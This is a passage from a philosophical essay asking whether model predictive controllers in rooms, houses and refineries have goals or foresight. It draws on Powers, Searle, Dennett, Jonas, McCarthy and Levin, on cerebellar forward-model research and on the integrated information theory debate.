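Taylor's own view was that purposeful behavior comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behavior will help bring it about. He allowed both to be tacit. A man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. If a belief requires so little, the controller's formula for the room might count as one. The remaining question is whether anything in the controller amounts to a desire.

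### The setpoint as the goal

The setpoint is an obvious candidate for the controller's purpose. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, treats behavior as the control of what an organism perceives. In his theory, a control system's purpose is to hold a perceived quantity at an internal reference value, which it does by comparing the two and acting to reduce any difference. A driver in a gusty crosswind constantly moves the wheel to keep her view of the car's position in its lane the same. To find out what a system is controlling, an observer can disturb one quantity after another and see which disturbances the system opposes.

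This locates the goal inside the system, which avoids a difficulty in the 1943 definition. People look for treasure that doesn't exist, so their purpose can't be a relation to the treasure. A thermostat in a room with a broken window likewise has a setpoint of 20 °C even if the room never reaches it. It also matters less that someone else chose the setpoint, because Powers thought that higher control systems in organisms set the reference values of lower ones.

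Suppose a lamp beside the thermometer makes it read three degrees too high. The controller brings the reading to 20 °C while the room stays at 17 °C. On Powers's account, the controller has achieved its purpose, because it controls only what it senses. The occupant, who wanted the room itself at 20 °C, is cold. The two goals are usually met together, but here only the controller's is met, so only the occupant has a reason to move the lamp.

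The setpoint works well as the goal of a simple thermostat, but less well as the goal of MPC. The heated-room controller has no reference value for 6:00. It chooses 15 °C then because of a requirement about 7:00, and it would choose a different temperature if the occupant's plans or the electricity price changed. A refinery controller has hundreds of variables, many with only an upper and a lower limit. The cost function is the closest thing to an overall goal.

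### What a refinery controller minimizes

The industrial cost functions that Qin and Badgwell describe penalize missed targets, large valve movements, breaches of soft limits, and valve positions that differ from the preferred ones. Optimizers above the controller use prices to set the targets. People with different jobs therefore supply different parts of the controller's objective.

| Ingredient | Who usually supplies it | Why it is there |
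| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices of feed, fuel and products | Planners | To find the most profitable targets |
| Limits on temperatures, pressures and flows | Operators and process engineers | To protect the equipment and the quality of the product |
| Weights on missed targets and breached limits | Control engineers | To decide what gives way when the controller can't meet them all |
| Weights on valve movements | Control engineers | To keep the plant steady when the model is wrong |

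The last row is the strangest if we read the cost function as a list of things that somebody wants. In the room that has to stay at 20 °C, the controller minimized the squared temperature error plus 64v², where v is the change in heater power. No occupant cares about v². An engineer adds the term because without it the controller would trust its model completely. With a one-hour horizon and no penalty, it would set v = −0.1e, where e is the present error, and the model predicts that this removes the whole error within the hour. But suppose that changes in power have two and a half times the effect that the model predicts. The room then follows

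e_next = 0.8e + 20v = −1.2e

A room that starts one degree too cold is 1.2 degrees too warm an hour later, then 1.44 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing until the heater reaches its limits. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same fault in machines that overshoot, and compared it with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. With the penalty, the controller sets v = −0.05e, so the next error is −0.2e, and a room that starts one degree too cold becomes 0.2 degrees too warm and then 0.04 degrees too cold.

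The engineer could have chosen a weight of 50 or 80 instead of 64. Engineers try out weights on a simulated plant and adjust them again once the controller is running, until the loop behaves well. The controller therefore minimizes a sum of squared degrees and squared valve movements, in proportions that somebody found to work, and making that sum small may not be anyone's aim.

Observers can't infer the number in the penalty from the controller's behavior either. The two-hour controller with a penalty of 64v² acts exactly like a one-hour controller with a penalty of about 48.5v². Anyone who identifies a controller's goal with its cost function therefore has to say that these two have different goals, even though they would always heat every room in the same way.

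It is more natural to say that both have the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C without wild swings. That describes what their actions have in common across all disturbances, and the engineer uses the cost function to get them to do it. A refinery controller's goal would likewise be to hold the unit near its targets and within its limits. Profit seems to be the goal of the optimizer above the controller, or of the company, because the controller would keep holding the same targets even if the prices used to set them were years out of date.

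### Minimizing operating cost directly

Economic MPC narrows this gap by putting the operating cost into the function the controller minimizes. In the original heated-room example, the controller minimized energy, and the best plan was 0.875 of full power at 5:00 and full power at 6:00. If the electricity for an hour at full power costs 10 cents at 5:00 and 20 cents at 6:00, that plan costs 28.75 cents. Full power at 5:00 followed by 0.9 at 6:00 warms the room equally well for 28 cents, although it uses slightly more energy. Heating earlier saves money whenever the price at 5:00 is less than 0.8 times the price at 6:00, because a fifth of the early heat leaks away.

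Ellis and Alanqar simulated a house in Phoenix, Arizona, during the first week of August. Electricity cost 46.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on weekday afternoons from 3:00 to 6:00, and 5.5 cents at night and on weekends. Their controller cooled the house in advance, and the week's cooling cost $46.84. An ordinary schedule set to the middle of the occupants' comfort range cost $62.69, and one set to the warm end cost $58.10.

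Here the minimized quantity is close to something that a person wants, namely a small electricity bill. But even this cost function contains more than the bill. Leaving out the notation for the forecasts, it is

J = Σ r(Q + pε + sδ)

where r is the price of electricity in each quarter of an hour, Q is the load on the air conditioner, ε is how far the house strays outside the comfort range and δ is the change in the setpoint. The constants p and s are weights. Since r multiplies everything in the brackets, a degree of discomfort at 4:00 in the afternoon counts more than eight times as much as a degree of discomfort at midnight. Nobody dislikes heat eight times as much in the afternoon. The multiplication probably does a useful job, because it stops high prices from tempting the controller to let the house get too hot, but as a statement of what the occupants want it is false.

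Economic MPC also challenges the idea that a goal is a reference value. The controller in Phoenix has a comfort range but no target temperature within it. The setpoint it chooses for the thermostat below it depends on electricity prices, so the electricity company can change the bedroom's temperature by changing its tariff. The thermostat has a reference value, but the controller only has a cost to minimize. One could call zero dollars the controller's reference value, but the cost of cooling in Phoenix in August will never be close to zero.

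The controller's goal therefore depends partly on the level at which we describe the controller. But the description at each level has to fit what the controller does when prices, limits or temperatures change. It is harder to say whether such a goal belongs to the controller, since every part of it came from somebody else.

### Purposes on loan

The philosopher John Searle thought that a controller has no purposes of its own. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he noted that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and explained that they do so because our tools are extensions of our purposes. Words on a page have a meaning only because people use them to mean something, and on Searle's view a thermostat has a goal only in the same way. Philosophers call such meanings and purposes derived. A thing has a derived purpose only because a designer or user gave it one.

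Some of Searle's critics replied that a program lacks understanding only while it is disconnected from the world, and that cameras and limbs would connect it. A refinery controller is already connected to the world through its thermometers and valves. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, recount Searle's answer that all a camera does is deliver more symbols, and all the motors do is turn symbols into movement. They add that what a machine computes depends on how an observer chooses to divide up its physical states, so the computation has no significance of its own. They are writing about consciousness, but the argument would also apply to purposes. Arguably, a voltage in the control cabinet stands for 20 °C only because an engineer calibrated it.

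That example is weaker than it looks. Like the 0.8 in the room's model, the stored target can be read in a way that correctly predicts what the controller will do, in this case as 20 °C. That reading doesn't require knowing the engineer's intentions, though they explain why 20 °C is worth aiming at. In a greenhouse, the controller would hold the same temperature in the same way, but for the sake of seedlings instead of a sleeper. Dretske made a similar point about gauges. The pointer of a fuel gauge depends on the level in the tank whatever anyone thinks, but it has the job of indicating that level only because we gave it that job.

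Dennett's reply, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), begins with someone who wants to stay alive in a refrigerated capsule until the 25th century. She could install the capsule somewhere with a good power supply and hope that the site stays safe. Or she could build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and move away from danger. She can't foresee what the robot will meet over the next four centuries, and it will have to compete or cooperate with other people's robots. She therefore has to let it work out its own plans and intermediate goals, and it might take up projects that she would have hated.

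On Searle's view, everything this robot seeks is only an extension of its owner's wish to survive. Dennett points out that biologists describe people in much the same way. Richard Dawkins, for example, called organisms survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. If the robot's purposes are unreal because they derive from its owner's, then ours are unreal because they derive from our genes' "interests". Dennett concludes that our own purposes are derived too, and that this doesn't make them any less real.

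Critics can answer that genes don't want anything, so no earlier owner has a claim on human purposes, whereas the robot's owner is asleep inside it. This difference is real, but it's odd for it to decide the matter. If a process with no purposes can produce creatures that have them, it is hard to see why a designer who copied those creatures exactly would fail just because she did it on purpose. People also get many of their purposes from others. A guard protects a warehouse because her employer asked her to, but she is still trying to protect it.

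Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes between the origin of an agent's goals and whom the agent answers to. An agent can be autonomous even if its goals came from outside, as long as it does not act under a mandate, meaning an authorization to act on someone's behalf that they can revoke. The guard acts under such a mandate, and so would a refinery controller if it were an agent. Ferreira also requires more of an agent than feedback, because feedback explains how a system pursues a target that is already active but not how one possible target comes to matter more than another.

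Dennett's argument supports attributing purposes to the robot much more than to the refinery controller. The robot's purposes look like its own because it has worked out so many of them and might come to reject the one it started with. The heated-room controller does derive an intermediate goal that the occupant never mentioned, 15 °C at 6:00. But it can't reconsider the 20 °C target, and it drops the 15 °C goal as soon as the calculation gives another number. The fact that a designer supplied a purpose doesn't show that the purpose is unreal, but some other argument is needed to show that the controller has one.

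### Having something to lose

Another tradition holds that what is missing is the precariousness of living things. The philosopher Hans Jonas criticized the 1943 essay in a 1953 article, later a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought the essay confused serving a purpose with having one. The essay treats a clock as only serving its owner, and Jonas thought the same was true of the torpedo. A torpedo with feedback is a better servant than a clock, but the outcome doesn't matter to it. A machine still exists when it stands idle, but an animal has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it dies. An animal therefore has needs, and Jonas thought that only a being with needs can have purposes.

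In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) build a related idea into their definition of an agent. They require an agent to be a system that marks itself off from its surroundings, is the source of its activity, and regulates that activity by its own norms. Those norms come from what the system needs to keep existing. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets the definition because sugar sustains the processes that make it swim. The heated-room controller does not meet it, since a cold bedroom counts as a failure only because the occupant wants it warm, and the cold does not threaten the controller's existence.

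In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) add anticipation to the requirements for agency. They start from the observation that an organism's working parts, such as its enzymes and membranes, decay and have to be remade by other parts, at different speeds. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own parts like this, and goal-directed if its activity favors its continued existence. Such a system becomes an agent when its organization gives rise to anticipation that adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. Their objection to earlier accounts, including that of Barandiaran and colleagues, is that flames, hurricanes and thermostats also return to stable states. This seems a little unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who already rule out the thermostat by requiring that a system have its own norms.

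By this standard, MPC has the last ingredient, since it adjusts its behavior in light of possible futures. It lacks the earlier ones, because people make its parts, replace them and decide what they are for. López-Díaz and Gershenson follow the usual view that a hammer or thermostat gets its function from its user or designer. They don't treat this as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

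Some controllers protect themselves. Suppose a refinery's MPC computer stands beside the reactor whose pressure it keeps below a limit. If it failed to control the pressure, the reactor would explode and destroy the computer too. The controller might therefore seem to have something at stake.

Contributing to one's own survival can't be enough, though, because a spring-loaded relief valve does that too, by opening before the pressure gets high enough to destroy it. The controller's survival also plays no part in how it chooses valve settings. It would choose the same ones if it ran on a computer a hundred miles away. If an engineer reversed the sign of the pressure penalty, it would drive the reactor toward an explosion just as efficiently.

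A more demanding case is a power station whose controller runs on the station's own electricity. If it controls the boiler badly, the power fails and the controller stops. This is closer to the bacterium, since the controller's activity now helps keep the controller running. But when the power returns, the controller restarts undamaged, while a bacterium that stops for long enough falls apart. To close this gap, engineers would have to build a plant that repaired its own boiler, made its own chips and bought its own fuel. The self-maintaining system would then be the whole plant, and the controller would be one of its organs. An oil company is already somewhat like this, since it pays for repairs and replacement controllers from its refinery's earnings. Perhaps the controller is to the company roughly what a heart is to an animal, a part that has a function and can fail but that nobody thinks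 wants anything.

People who pursue aims that harm them pose the opposite problem. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, a climber risks her life to reach a summit, and a smoker walks through the rain to buy cigarettes. These actions are as clearly purposeful as any, but none of them helps the person survive. If a system's norms came only from the conditions of its survival, the hunger striker's refusal to eat would count as a malfunction.

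Defenders of the view can reply that a living body makes someone able to have purposes without determining what those purposes are. Some add that habits, careers and political commitments also maintain themselves, in that each act of loyalty to a cause makes the next more likely. On this account, the hunger striker is preserving one identity in a way that harms another.

Both versions of the answer have a problem. If a creature's purposes need not serve its survival once it has them, we need a further argument to show that only self-maintaining bodies can have purposes in the first place. And if a pattern of behavior counts as an identity because it keeps itself going, some software will have an identity. A program that stays in use because its forecasts save money would be a candidate, though it has no metabolism. Jonas had something stronger in mind than self-maintenance. He thought that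 an animal, unlike a flame that sustains itself by melting its own wax, cares whether it lives.

The best reason to deny that a refinery controller has purposes of its own is that nothing goes well or badly for it. One can accept this without believing that only metabolism could make things go well or badly for something.

### Looking ahead without wanting anything

Rosenblueth and colleagues made prediction a subdivision of purpose, so by their scheme nothing can predict in the relevant sense without having a goal. Choosing by consequences does require ranking some above others, which is why many people find this scheme natural, but the ranking needn't be anyone's wish, least of all the controller's. The controller finds the cheapest way to warm the room if the occupant enters 20 °C, and works out equally well that the heater should stay off if a prankster enters the coldest possible room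 at 7:00. The model and the search are the same, and it is coherent to say that the controller looks ahead in both cases and wants neither result.

A travel agent can work out that a client who takes the early train will miss the ferry, and book a later ferry, without wanting to visit the island herself. She has other wishes, including a wish to be paid. These may explain why she looked at the timetable, but they aren't part of the reasoning by which she foresaw the missed ferry. To say that the refinery controller has foresight but no purposes is to claim that this kind of reasoning can exist in something with no wishes of its own.

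Purpose without foresight is just as coherent. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces feedback devices back to Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose water clock needed a tank that stayed at a constant level. A modern toilet tank does the same with a float and a valve. If feedback toward a goal is enough for purpose, these devices have purposes, though the float never predicts anything. If purpose also needs a life to preserve, a bacterium that swims toward sugar by responding only to present and recent concentrations still qualifies. If it needs someone who cares, an amnesic patient who can't say what might happen tomorrow may still want a cup of tea and get up to make one.

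## Whether the case refutes the definitions or shows that refineries have foresight

If something can look ahead without wanting anything, the refinery controller's lack of purposes doesn't settle whether it has foresight. The rest of the dispute depends on three statements.

1. Anything that predicts the results of its possible actions with a model, and chooses what to do by those predictions, has foresight.
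2. The refinery controller does this.
3. The refinery controller does not have foresight.

Each of the three statements is plausible by itself, but they can't all be true. The second is the hardest to give up. Changing an online controller's stored model changes its actions to suit the new model, so the predictions are more than a way of describing the controller. A critic could object that many refinery solvers never simulate alternative futures one by one, but the Neurothermostat does, and it could replace the refinery in the argument. One can therefore accept that the refinery has foresight, reject the definition in the first statement, or hold that "foresight" has different meanings in the first and third statements.

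### Accepting that the refinery has foresight

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even ordinary thermostats have beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

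McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to an on-off thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He preferred the fewest beliefs that would account for a thing's behavior, which gives a stone none. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he had chosen the example partly as a provocation. But when the upstairs of his own house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

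The refinery suits McCarthy's argument better than the thermostat does. If we say that an operator turned down a furnace because she foresaw that it would pass its limit in 20 minutes, we imply that she had a forecast and would have left the furnace alone if the forecast had been different. Both are true of the controller too. Describing the controller this way also helps someone who sees a valve closing for no visible reason, since it suggests checking the forecast.

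McCarthy also defined deliberate action, and the heated-room controller can meet his definition. An output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different and everything else stayed the same. This makes sense only within a theory that treats the intentions as a separate component that can be changed without changing the rest. The controller's target is a separate number, and changing it alone can change the heater setting.

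In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) reaches a similar position by arranging systems along a continuum of agency according to how best to influence them. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts. To change what a device with a setpoint does, someone only has to enter a new setpoint, without knowing how the device will reach it. Animals respond to rewards, and a good argument can change what a person does. Levin sees no sharp line between knowing something and "knowing" it in quotation marks. He thinks experiments should decide where any system, evolved or designed, belongs on the continuum.

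On this continuum, MPC belongs among the devices with setpoints, perhaps a little further along than the on-off thermostat. Ellis and Alanqar's controller responds to new information, such as an updated forecast of electricity prices, as well as to its settings, while an on-off thermostat doesn't use forecasts. Levin warns against placing a system too far along, for example by attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, because that doesn't help anyone predict or control it. Attributing foresight to the refinery controller does help people predict or control it, at least a little.

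### Rejecting the definition

The case for keeping the third statement begins with Searle (1980), who quoted McCarthy's claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in order to reject it. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument, but he gave a reason why it matters. A science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it can't do that if it implies that they all have beliefs.

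The same reasoning applies to foresight. Most people who defined foresight were thinking about humans and other animals, which have wants, perception and much else besides prediction. A definition could leave out something essential and still fit every known case until someone built a machine that had only the prediction. According to an ancient story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes refuted him by plucking a chicken. On this view, the refinery controller refutes the definitions of foresight in the same way, because it meets them without having foresight.

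McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty sets and single objects, but a number system should include 0 and 1. The history of mathematics supports him, since Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, which excludes 1, and later mathematicians abandoned that intuition because arithmetic works better without it. MPC also has a simplest case, the controller with a horizon of one step. That controller left the heated room too cold, but the theory covers it without a special rule.

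Searle's worry about finding minds everywhere is also weaker for foresight than for belief. Telephones and livers don't choose actions by predicting their results, and neither do most of the devices in a refinery, so the first statement still separates things that look ahead from things that don't.

Searle's paper is best known for a different argument, which supports his side better. He imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. His answers to questions in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Suppose a very fast clerk in a windowless office receives a sheet of numbers every minute, works through a page of instructions and sends one number back. She is running MPC on a furnace without knowing it. Her calculations keep the furnace within its limits, but she foresees nothing about it. If someone explained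 what the numbers stood for, she could do the same calculations and foresee that the furnace was about to overheat. Foresight therefore seems to require understanding what the calculations are about.

McCarthy answered the original version by calling the man in the room Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, and arguing that Jekyll may understand Chinese even though Hyde doesn't. Similarly, the clerk doesn't foresee anything about the furnace, but the process she carries out, which is connected to thermometers and valves, might. Her case shows that a prediction can take place inside a person without being her foresight, but it leaves open whether the prediction is foresight of some other kind.

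### Dividing the concept

Something similar may happen whenever a person reaches for a cup. According to *Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor*, signals from the muscles take about 50 milliseconds to reach the cortex, and visual signals take about 100 milliseconds to reach its higher visual areas. A fast movement that relied on information this old would tend to overshoot.

Engineers have the same difficulty with processes that respond after a long delay. *A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters* describes one of their solutions, the Smith predictor. The controller sends a copy of each command to a model of the plant and acts on the model's estimate of the present state without waiting for the measurement. It also stores each estimate until the corresponding measurement arrives, then compares the two and corrects any difference.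 In 1993 Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, works this way. Its forward model would predict what a person is about to feel and see as a result of her own motor commands.

The 2024 review *Cerebellar Functions Beyond Movement and Learning* reports a consensus that forward prediction is the cerebellum's main role. The recordings in *Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor* fit this view because the cerebellum's current output predicted its future input. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, a model matched the reaching movements of healthy people when it included a Smith predictor, and those of patients with cerebellar damage when it did not.

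*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* disputes Miall's hypothesis. It argues that damage to the cerebellum could disturb timing or learned associations instead of prediction, and that cerebellar neurons carry too many signals at once for recordings to isolate a forecast. But *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus*, a 2026 study of monkeys, describes the evidence for a forward model as strong. On balance, the evidence seems to favor Miall's hypothesis, at least for movement.

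An experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer, described in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*, suggests that such predictions aren't the person's own foresight. People moved a cursor to a target while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path away from the hand's path. When the experimenters told them to aim to one side to compensate, they hit the target at once, but over the next trials they began to drift off it. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* reports the same drift with a 45-degree rotation when the aiming point stayed visible. Once the drift became large, people began to change their aim to offset it.

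The drift is strange because people had already solved the problem. A common explanation involves two predictions. Suppose the screen turns every movement 45 degrees counterclockwise. A woman aims 45 degrees clockwise of the target, expecting the cursor to land on it, and it does. But her motor system predicts that the cursor will go where she aims, so it treats the 45-degree difference as an error and shifts her next movement further clockwise, say by 5 degrees. Her hand then moves 50 degrees clockwise of the target, and the cursor misses by 5 degrees.

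The woman correctly foresaw where the cursor would land, but a process in her brain predicted something else and spoiled her next attempt. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* describes this kind of adaptation as automatic, slower than deliberate strategy and outside awareness. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* equates the strategy with practical reasoning and the conscious intentions that result from it. It would be odd to say that the woman foresaw both outcomes.

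This gives "foresight" two meanings. It can be a kind of control, in which a mechanism predicts and adjusts its output accordingly, or it can be something that a person or animal does. The woman can tell the experimenter what she expects, bet on it or use it to miss on purpose, whereas her motor system's prediction affects only how she moves. If foresight is a kind of control, the refinery controller has it and the third statement is false, but if it is something a person or animal does, the first is false. The contradiction arises only for someone who switches meanings partway through.

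The cerebellum supports this division less than it may appear to. A forward model predicts the result of a command already sent and need not choose among possible actions, so it doesn't quite fit the first statement. Also, the motor system's prediction isn't the woman's, because she expects something different. The controller isn't part of a person who could expect something different from what it predicts, and since it does only one thing, its predictions are available for everything it does.

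The second meaning must therefore require a creature to have several concerns and to be able to use an expectation for any of them. Machines could meet part of that requirement. A household robot that used one forecast of a cold night to heat the bedroom, order fuel and warn the occupant would come closer to meeting it than the refinery controller does.

Levin's paper contains an objection to dividing concepts at all. Newton explained falling objects and the Moon's orbit with the single idea of gravity, and a separate word for the Moon's case would have hidden what they had in common. The Smith predictor shows the same kind of unity, since one design may describe both a chemical plant and an arm. But physicists also separate mass from weight, which everyday speech treats as the same, because an astronaut on the Moon loses most of her weight but none of her mass. The two kinds of foresight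 likewise diverge in the cursor experiment, which is a better reason to separate them than wanting to avoid an awkward conclusion about refineries.

### How much weight the intuition deserves

The third statement rests mostly on an intuition, and a 2014 dispute about consciousness depended on a similar one. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). To find it, one divides a system in two, measures how much each part's behavior depends on the other, and repeats this for every possible division. Φ is roughly the lowest of these measurements. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch accept that some very simple systems may be slightly conscious. They also hold that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it faithfully simulated a human brain.

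In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a system can have an enormous Φ while doing something trivial. His main example is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, chosen so that every part of the output depends heavily on every part of the input. DVD players use related calculations to correct errors. If the list is long enough, the system's Φ is greater than any plausible value for the human brain.

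Tononi accepted this consequence in a reply that Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. He added that even a flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Under his theory, a single row of gates would not be conscious, because cutting the row in half breaks only one connection, however long the row is. Cutting a square grid of a million gates in half breaks about a thousand connections, so Φ grows with the size of the grid.

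Tononi thought facts should decide the matter rather than common sense, which for centuries held that the Sun circled the Earth. Aaronson answered that clear cases determine what a word means before any theory exists. If a new thermometer gave boiling water a lower temperature than ice, people would replace the thermometer. In his view, a theory of consciousness may surprise us about fish or fetuses, but if it implies that a grid of logic gates is conscious, it is a theory of something else. He jokingly suggested a "two-state solution", with one word for consciousness as people ordinarily mean it and another for whatever Φ measures.

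The refinery controller isn't a clear case, so Aaronson's argument supports Searle less than it seems to. People learn the word "foresight" from someone who packed an umbrella and someone who didn't, and a falling stone clearly lacks it. The first statement classifies these cases correctly. The refinery controller is more like Aaronson's fish, a case that few people had in mind and that a good definition could help to decide. Ordinary usage is also unsettled about foresight in machines. People readily say that a chess program saw a trap coming, whereas hardly anyone says that a DVD player has feelings.

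The two disputes differ more deeply because foresight may be functional, meaning that whether something has it depends only on what its parts do. Aaronson remarks that one can always imagine a being with a huge Φ and no experience, so a complete description of how the grid works would leave open whether it has experience. A complete description of the controller would include what it predicts, how far ahead, and how the prediction affects the valves. It's hard to say what further fact could underlie the intuition that the controller lacks foresight.

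The cerebellum also came up in the dispute about consciousness. In support of his theory, Tononi noted that removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, even though it has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. He attributed this to its wiring, which seems poorly suited to integrating information. Aaronson asked how anyone could know that the cerebellum didn't have a separate consciousness. No experiment seems able to rule that out, whereas physiologists use electrodes to investigate whether the cerebellum makes predictions.

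Adam McKenty, commenting on Aaronson's post, gave another reason to distrust intuitions about consciousness. Each person can observe consciousness directly only in herself. Someone who had felt heat only in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. This problem is less serious for foresight, because an observer can compare predictions with results in many kinds of machine.

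If foresight is functional, the intuition that a refinery lacks it either reflects how people use the word or responds to some function that the controller lacks. Anyone who relies on the intuition should be able to name that function. For people who think foresight requires picturing the future, as in mental time travel, the question is partly about consciousness, and their intuition deserves as much weight as other intuitions about consciousness.

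### Looking for the missing condition

According to the same ancient story, Plato's followers answered Diogenes by adding "with broad nails" to the definition. Someone who rejects the first statement needs to add a better condition to the definition of foresight. The table compares the main candidates and doesn't count derived purposes.

| System | Acts before the need arises | Responds at once to a new target | Predicts as it acts | Learned its own model | Has purposes of its own | Can consider new kinds of event |
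| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-off thermostat | No | Yes | No | Has no model | No | No |
| Timer | Yes | No | No | Has no model | No | No |
| Explicit MPC | Yes | If the target is an input | No | No | No | No |
| Online MPC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| MPC with a learned model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly, at best |
| Scrub jay | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Partly, if it has one | Yes | Unknown |
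| Person | Yes | Usually | Often | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The first two conditions can't exclude the refinery, since a timer meets one and an on-off thermostat meets the other. Requiring a prediction at the moment of action would still count the refinery as having foresight, but would exclude the woman who decided on Sunday what to do if it snowed on Monday. The learning condition excludes a refinery only until its engineers set the controller to refit its own model, and it wrongly excludes a walker who plans with a borrowed map.

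Having purposes of one's own is the only condition in the table that clearly separates the animals from the machines. It doesn't exclude any clear case of foresight, because everyone who clearly has foresight also wants things. But the travel agent who foresaw that her client would miss the ferry didn't use her own wishes in her reasoning. The condition therefore excludes the refinery for a reason that seems unrelated to how it looks ahead. Adding "with broad nails" to the definition of a human as a featherless biped, in order to exclude a plucked chicken, had the same problem.

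Someone who thinks foresight requires wants could say that the future matters only to a creature that has them. This helps explain why foresight is valuable to people and animals, but not why a system without wants couldn't have it.

The last condition is more relevant, because it concerns which futures a system can consider. A person who smells smoke can foresee a fire, while the heated-room controller can't. But this ability comes in degrees, and it seems to measure how broad someone's foresight is. A chess player absorbed in a game may consider only the movements of 32 pieces, but she is still looking ahead. If an injury left a woman able to foresee only room temperatures, her foresight would be very narrow, but it would be strange to say that she had none.

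Requiring both of the last two conditions would exclude every controller in the table. It would also nearly restate the second meaning of "foresight", something a creature with various concerns does. So looking for a missing condition tends to lead back to dividing the concept.

### Whether a graded profile answers the question

Another response is to describe each system by its row in the table instead of deciding whether or not it has foresight. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose something like this for agency, replacing an all-or-none verdict with a profile of signatures that experimenters could test for. They order kinds of organization by which relations each one keeps, and some pairs cannot be ranked against each other.

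Likewise, in the table, the timer can act early and the on-off thermostat can respond to a new target, but neither can do both. Neither has more foresight than the other, so a single scale wouldn't fit all seven rows. A profile therefore suits foresight better than Levin's single continuum.

A profile of a controller's abilities answers most practical questions better than a verdict on whether it has foresight. An engineer deciding whether to leave a refinery unattended overnight needs to know how far ahead the controller predicts, which variables it covers and whether it can detect errors in its model. The verdict would tell her almost none of this. Adlam and colleagues take a similarly practical view of agency. They don't claim that there is one correct notion of it, and they chose theirs to study the deliberation that people do every day.

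But a profile can also be a way of avoiding the question. Someone who proposes a sufficient condition for foresight has already said which profile is enough. Similarly, listing every man's number of hairs wouldn't settle whether a definition of baldness was correct. We would still have to compare the definition with men who are clearly bald and men who clearly aren't.

The profile affects the argument if it shows that the refinery controller is a borderline case of foresight, as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness. In that case, the third statement isn't clearly true, so it can't be used to refute the definition. The first statement isn't clearly true either, because it definitely counts the controller as having foresight and the ordinary concept doesn't. Someone who takes this view can't use the refinery to prove Rosen wrong, or use Rosen's definition to prove that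 the refinery has foresight.
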